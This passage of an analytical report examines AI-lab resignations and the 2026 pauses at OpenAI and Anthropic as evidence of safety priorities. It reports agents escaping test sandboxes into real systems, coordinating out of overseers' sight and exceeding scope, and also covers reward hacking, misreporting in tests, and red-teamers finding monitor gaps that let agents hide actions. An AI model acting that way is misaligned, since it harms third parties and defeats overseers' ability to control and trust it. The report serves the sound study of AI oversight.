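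The episode may have a lasting effect on what other employees say. Korbak reported hearing from colleagues who were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. By contrast, when Brundage left in 2024, he told colleagues that people usually overestimate the consequences of speaking up.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people try voice for longer before they leave. Hirschman also noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave when they have a better alternative, so the organisation loses those who would have complained most effectively.

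This makes leavers a biased sample of the staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people on a team of 30 are very worried about their company. If each worried person has a 60 per cent chance of leaving and each of the others has a 20 per cent chance, then on average 12 worried people and two others will leave. A journalist who interviews those 14 leavers will find that 86 per cent are very worried, and one who interviews the 16 who stayed will find that 50 per cent are. Neither figure matches the 67 per cent in the original team.

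Worried employees may stay because they think they can still change something. Hirschman pointed out that leaving doesn't protect people from harms that affect everyone. A researcher who expects her employer to lose control of a superintelligence, for example, will be in danger wherever she works. If she thinks her presence makes losing control even slightly less likely, her fear gives her a reason to stay. Hubinger's public estimate shows that a researcher can stay despite thinking that human extinction is quite likely, so staying isn't evidence of feeling safe.

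Turner spent months raising concerns inside Google DeepMind about its Pentagon deal before he quit. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes how he sent a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never replied to Turner. About 600 of Google's nearly 195,000 employees, or 0.3 per cent, signed a petition against classified work.

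Complaints are more powerful when the person making them could credibly leave. Turner therefore tried to persuade Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to take a stand, because losing Dean would have been a disaster for the company. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Turner doesn't think he used his full influence over Google's own deal. Dean left to start a company in August 2026, after Google had signed the deal.

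Speaking up can also express a more specific concern than resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. The letter concerns one failure mode, AI speeding up its own development, and far more people signed it than have ever resigned in protest. But signing requires much less sacrifice than resigning, so each signature is weaker evidence of how strongly a person feels.

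### What contracts and shares keep quiet

For several years, departing OpenAI staff stood to lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign lifetime non-disparagement terms. For many people, those shares were most of their total pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and the terms became public the day after Leike left. OpenAI dropped the terms soon afterwards.

Such terms make a leaver's silence weaker evidence of approval. Suppose half of all leavers are critical of the company, and contented leavers say nothing. A critic speaks publicly with probability 0.5 if she is free to do so, and 0.05 if she would lose her shares. If a leaver who was free to speak stays silent, the chance that she is a critic falls from 50 per cent to 33 per cent (0.25/0.75). If she was bound by the agreement, it falls only to 49 per cent (0.475/0.975). The silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024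 is therefore almost no evidence that they approved of the company.

Ordinary confidentiality obligations still subtly limit what departing staff say in public. An employee can write that her company is moving too fast without revealing anything secret, but if she writes that a particular grader rewarded cheating in a particular training run, she may expose technical details she promised to protect. Public resignation statements would therefore tend to be about pace and culture even if everyone who left had a specific failure in mind.

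Equity also affects when people leave. Startups usually grant it in stages, and employees who leave before the first stage, called the "cliff", get nothing. Ivan Vendrov resigned from Anthropic in April 2023 after about eight months, before his cliff, partly because he doubted that the company's approach to alignment would scale. He published his account only later, according to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*. He says he hadn't thought about the equity, so giving it up is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks. An employee with the same doubts who needed the money might have stayed until the cliff.

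Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its staff another reason to delay leaving, because shares are much more useful once their owners can sell them. If a group of Anthropic's safety researchers resigns in 2027, the timing may have more to do with when they could sell their shares than with any change in the company's priorities. Former employees who still hold shares also lose money if their criticism slows the company down.

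Non-compete clauses can delay news of a departure, even though they don't restrict what people can say. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most of these clauses. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete that is reasonable in length and scope. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were using "strict noncompetes" to hold on to leading AI researchers. A London researcher who has to wait a year before joining Anthropic might say nothing in the meantime, especially if her old employer is still paying her. Her move would then become public a year after the decision that caused it, and observers may connect it with the wrong event.

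### Moves between developers

People who join a competitor have compared at least two companies, sometimes with inside knowledge of both. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). He had given up on OpenAI's safety culture and could have gone to a university, so his choice suggests that he expected Anthropic to support the same kind of work. Schulman followed in August 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate more on alignment. But he left after about six months for Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, so his move to Anthropic is a less convincing endorsement of the company.

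Engineers in general have also tended to move towards Anthropic. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Part of this imbalance is due to company size. If 11 people move from a company of 5,000 to a company of 1,000 and one moves back, the larger company loses 0.22 per cent of its staff and the smaller one 0.1 per cent, so employees of the larger company were only about twice as likely to switch. Engineers may also have preferred Anthropic because its shares had more room to rise or because they liked using Claude.

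Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team. His move does not show that he thought OpenAI was more careful, because a safety specialist who wants to reduce risk may prefer the company with more left to fix, or the job with more authority. Safety staff who hold the same opinion of two companies could therefore move in opposite directions, some to the company they trust more and others to the one that worries them more.

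Turner's choice is easier to interpret because he had no new employer. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and pointed out that people who move between leading laboratories often get a large bonus. He later said that both OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down. Someone who mainly wanted better pay or a better position would have been less likely to refuse, so his explanation deserves more weight than that of someone who moved to a better-paid job.

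Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, returned to OpenAI in October 2026. He had left in May to work on making AI more useful in the economy, so his departure was not a protest. According to Infobae, he said that AI progress had since entered a phase in which the safety of increasingly capable systems had to become a central priority. Pachocki had asked him to come back to work on the pace of progress and how it should affect OpenAI's strategy.

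The return of one professor is a small commitment of resources, and neither Mądry nor Pachocki gave Mądry's formal title. Still, OpenAI asked a former safety leader to work on how fast the company should go, in the same month that Robinson accused it in an essay of going too fast, which suggests that at least some executives took the question seriously. Like most of the resignations, the appointment concerns danger from capable AI in general, so it doesn't show whether Mądry will spend more time on cyberattacks, scheming or self-improvement.

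### Which conclusions survive

The complaint that companies are moving too fast and too carelessly remains credible despite most of these doubts. People in governance, safety reporting and model training have made it, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bias among people who left can't fully explain it, because Hubinger and Marks agreed with much of Coxon's account while keeping their jobs, and more than a thousand other employees asked for ways to slow down. Altman and Amodei have accepted part of it too, although endorsing a slowdown of the whole industry is a smaller admission than saying their own companies have been reckless.

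Departures are much weaker evidence of which failure a developer neglects. Leike's exit suggests neglect of the control of superintelligent systems, but mainly because other sources show that his team lacked compute. Coxon's suggests neglect of the risk of AI speeding up its own development, and he had helped to train models at two of the companies involved. The three dismissed researchers identified the loss of readable reasoning, a concern that OpenAI's research leaders say they share. The DeepMind resignations are good evidence that some employees thought Google too willing to risk military misuse, but they reveal little about how it handles misaligned models.

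None of the people in the table said they left mainly because of weak defences against bioweapons. That could mean developers handle the problem well, or that the specialists who work on it are more used to secrecy. Biosecurity experts have good reason not to describe a gap in a company's defences while criminals could still use it.

Former employees give the best evidence about a neglected failure when they describe a particular decision. Kahn's six anonymous sources said which team had asked for compute, who had refused it and roughly when the shortage got worse. Those details show more about how much priority OpenAI gave to controlling superintelligence than any of the public resignation letters.

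## Decisions that cost the companies time or revenue in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training runs, took engineers off products and, in one case, withheld a finished model. These decisions help check inferences drawn from teams, grants and departures, because a company that stops work has to choose which work to stop and usually gives a reason. Most of the stoppages followed incidents in which AI agents accessed computer systems without permission.

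### The incidents behind the pauses

During a test of their hacking skills in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand and left each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI had been closely monitoring only the work it considered riskiest.

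On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' usual safeguards for the tests, and an outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told they had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. On 4 August UK AISI reported another incident, in which its testers had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and the model took unauthorised actions online.

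Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to the models as well as the test environment. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Neither fault requires a lasting hidden goal, so the incidents are better examples of agents exceeding their scope than of scheming.

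### What the companies stopped

The table lists the main decisions. The last column is an interpretation, since neither company has published a full estimate of what it lost.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid part of Mythos Preview's training (February) | Reward hacking | Three days of training | Repeating the lost work |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments (April) | Reward hacking and faulty environments | About a month | Fewer new training tasks |
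| Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy (April) | Stronger models and wider internal use of agents | Until early summer for most teams | Postponed features |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | July incidents | Resumed by 31 August | Later test results |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | July incidents | Several weeks, longer for some | Slower training |
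| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber capability | Two weeks | Later models |
| OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Later versions of Astra |
| OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models (September) | An agent reached the internet | 11 days | Later models and halted research |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Exceeding scope and misreporting actions in tests | Open-ended | Sales of a finished model |
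| Anthropic put off pretraining its next model (November) | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | A later launch |

The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's absence is not evidence that it never delayed anything, especially since Shah objects to making sacrifices just to signal concern.

OpenAI's pauses cost it little revenue at the time, because it kept selling its existing models. Delayed growth cost it more. OpenAI's revenue grew by about $3.3 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a two-week pause delayed all such growth by two weeks, OpenAI would lose about 2/13 of that amount, or $500 million, every quarter until it caught up. The true figure is probably much lower, since new models cause only some of the growth and OpenAI could use idle chips for other work. But even $50 million would be nearly seven times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment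 Project.

Other costs are easier to estimate. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it monitors, which is much less than 20 per cent of the company's total. At $350,000 a year each, Anthropic's 150 engineers would have cost about $13 million over three months, but the features they didn't build may have been worth far more. The engineers were about 3 per cent of the staff Anthropic had in November, and a larger share of the smaller staff it had in April.

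OpenAI also had to decide which work to restart first. In August it said it was moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments before other work, much of which had to wait. Two years earlier, its executives had routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra compute. If OpenAI did what it said, this order is one of the clearer signs that it had changed how it allocated resources.

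### Anthropic's decisions before the July incidents

A pause after a public attack is weaker evidence of a company's priorities than a pause before one, because almost any company would react to an attack. To use invented numbers, suppose a company that puts control of its agents first has a 0.9 chance of pausing after an attack and other companies have a 0.6 chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the chances of pausing without an attack are 0.3 and 0.05, the ratio is 6.

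Anthropic made three of its decisions before the July incidents. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes in its code to "the reviewer", even when nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding too many caveats to its answers because this earned a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments to keep the model from relearning these habits.

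By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

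These two decisions are good evidence that Anthropic took reward hacking seriously, because outsiders would probably not have noticed if it had kept training. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat, then tested it in simulations. The model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. It had behaved much better before this training. The experiment suggests why a company that fears agents exceeding their scope might stop work over reward hacking, even when the cheating looks harmless.

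The transfer of engineers is harder to interpret. Anthropic wanted to protect Mythos from well-resourced attackers and to control its own growing use of agents, but even a company that feared neither misuse nor misalignment would protect its most valuable product from theft. There was also a large gap, as Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where the July incidents happened.

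In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had also argued it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. It then paused parts of its work anyway, so the absence of a pledge did not reliably indicate whether Anthropic would stop any work.

### OpenAI's second pause

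OpenAI paused development in August partly because it concluded on 7 August that Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at that point, so it was partly keeping an earlier promise. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

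Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than accepting a fixed delay. By her test, OpenAI seems to have restarted too early. On 20 September, an agent in training that OpenAI had meant to work offline exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot.

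The new monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August the company had said staff should pause a run if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Staff missed that standard unless they first judged this alert to be less serious.

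OpenAI then stopped far more than the run that had gone wrong. During the 11-day pause, it had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents found ways to escape sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents could not "trivially exploit" any route to the internet while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

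The second pause is stronger evidence than the first that OpenAI now prioritizes containment. The agent had done much less damage than the agents in July, yet OpenAI stopped a wider range of work. OpenAI was also under much closer scrutiny by then.

### One model withheld, another released

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the release over safety concerns. In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain said that it "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and communicating with users (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She said OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that persistence also makes a model more likely to go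 past its instructions.

This decision is the best evidence in the table that OpenAI will give up revenue over misalignment. The faults appeared in tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI also confirmed the decision the day before its developer conference, when a new model would have been useful publicity. But an agent that misreports its work is a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for the decision regardless of its views on AI risk. It could also still sell the previous version.

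In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 while acknowledging that it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour. Less than three months later it withheld GPT-6.1 for what sound like similar faults. Those faults may have been worse, or more dangerous because the model was more capable. If neither is true, OpenAI most likely raised its standard for release because of the summer's incidents.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September is evidence against a general change of priorities. OpenAI cleared it for release 25 days after first warning that it might be at the Critical level, and confirmed the Critical rating in the same announcement. *Path to Astra* calls it OpenAI's most aligned model to date. OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave models very hard or impossible tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack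 them in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

UK AISI's results were less reassuring than OpenAI's. According to Mint, the institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both results can be true because OpenAI had designed its test around an attack it already knew about, and a model that has learned not to repeat one kind of attack may still attempt another.

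According to The Information, a technique that made Astra more powerful also let overseers see less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused", though Hindustan Times reported that he also worried publicly about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. If The Information was right, OpenAI accepted making Astra harder to monitor to make it more capable, in the same weeks that it was making monitoring one of its three main safeguards. OpenAI added chain-of-thought monitoring to the released model, but that protection depends on how much of its reasoning the model writes down.

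### Outside evaluators and what they may not see

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessors, including company computers, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. The arrangement probably costs Anthropic little money, but the company is giving up some secrecy.

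METR is the only evaluator with this much access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. A company that feared bioweapons most might impose the same restriction, because details of how a model could help make a pathogen are dangerous to publish. The tiers are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic wants more scrutiny of misalignment than of bioweapons.

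Anthropic's staff are not allowed to share customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture with METR. The restriction on architecture details matters most for detecting hidden reasoning, which the fired OpenAI researchers worried new architectures could allow. METR can still test how much a Claude model's written reasoning reveals, but it might not learn about a planned design that would reveal less until Anthropic has built it.

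On 5 November, METR published an early result of the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains there that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, which sounds broader than the narrow categories it had described in October. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, even though METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

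OpenAI's first experiment with embedded evaluators was smaller. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also redacted some of the evaluators' findings.

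### Which failures stopped work

Agents exceeding their scope caused most of the stoppages, and Astra's cyber capability contributed to two of them. Misreporting in tests contributed to the decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, and reward hacking led to Anthropic's decisions in February and April. None of the stoppages began with bioweapons, scheming, or humans being unable to check a model's work, though a model that schemed competently would behave well in the tests that lead companies to pause.

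OpenAI's framework predicted these decisions better than its teams and grants did. OpenAI had tracked cyber capability since the framework's first version in December 2023, and the April 2025 version required safeguards against misalignment for models that were good at hacking. The closure of Superalignment would have suggested that OpenAI was unlikely to stop training over misaligned behaviour. The disputed end of Preparedness came days before OpenAI slowed Astra over the kind of risk that team had assessed. The Fast Grants funded research on supervising superhuman models, which has not yet led OpenAI to stop any work. OpenAI's fellowship from spring 2026 was a better guide than the grants, since it listed "agentic oversight" as a priority.

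Anthropic's research choices were a better guide to its safety priorities. Its fellows had studied agents that blackmail people in simulated companies, and by January 2026 its fellowship covered AI control and security. But Anthropic had not applied that concern to its own outside evaluations, so its research was better evidence of what worried the company than of where it was careful.

The decisions that lost both companies the most time or revenue are better evidence of which failures have already happened than of which ones the companies fear most. Robinson's complaint that OpenAI fixes problems only as they arise fits this pattern. A company could most fear a failure that hasn't happened yet, and so have had no occasion to stop work over it.

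### Lawyers, regulators and investors

Breaking into another organisation's computers can lead to lawsuits and criminal investigations. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company worried only about legal risk would therefore focus on keeping agents off the internet, as OpenAI did in September. It would have less reason to care about a model that deceives its testers without harming anyone else.

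OpenAI and Anthropic also faced political pressure. House Democrats wrote to both companies demanding answers about rogue agents, The Next Web reported. OpenAI told the White House in advance that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI may have judged a voluntary pause less damaging than waiting for the government to order one. In September both companies, Google and three others signed a White House accord on independent review, so the embedded evaluators also helped them keep a public promise.

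A share listing could make a company more or less willing to pause training. Anthropic listed in November, and OpenAI may follow in early 2027. Investors want growth, which pauses threaten, but they also dislike scandals, and another attack like the one on Hugging Face could hurt a company more than losing a few weeks of training. OpenAI's August pause may therefore have been in its shareholders' interest even if none of its executives feared losing control of a model.

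Anthropic's February rollback is the hardest decision to explain in these ways. It came months before the break-ins became public, and nobody had a reason to sue over the model's notes to an imaginary reviewer. Anthropic still had a commercial reason to act, because customers dislike models that fake their results, and three days of training was a fairly small loss.
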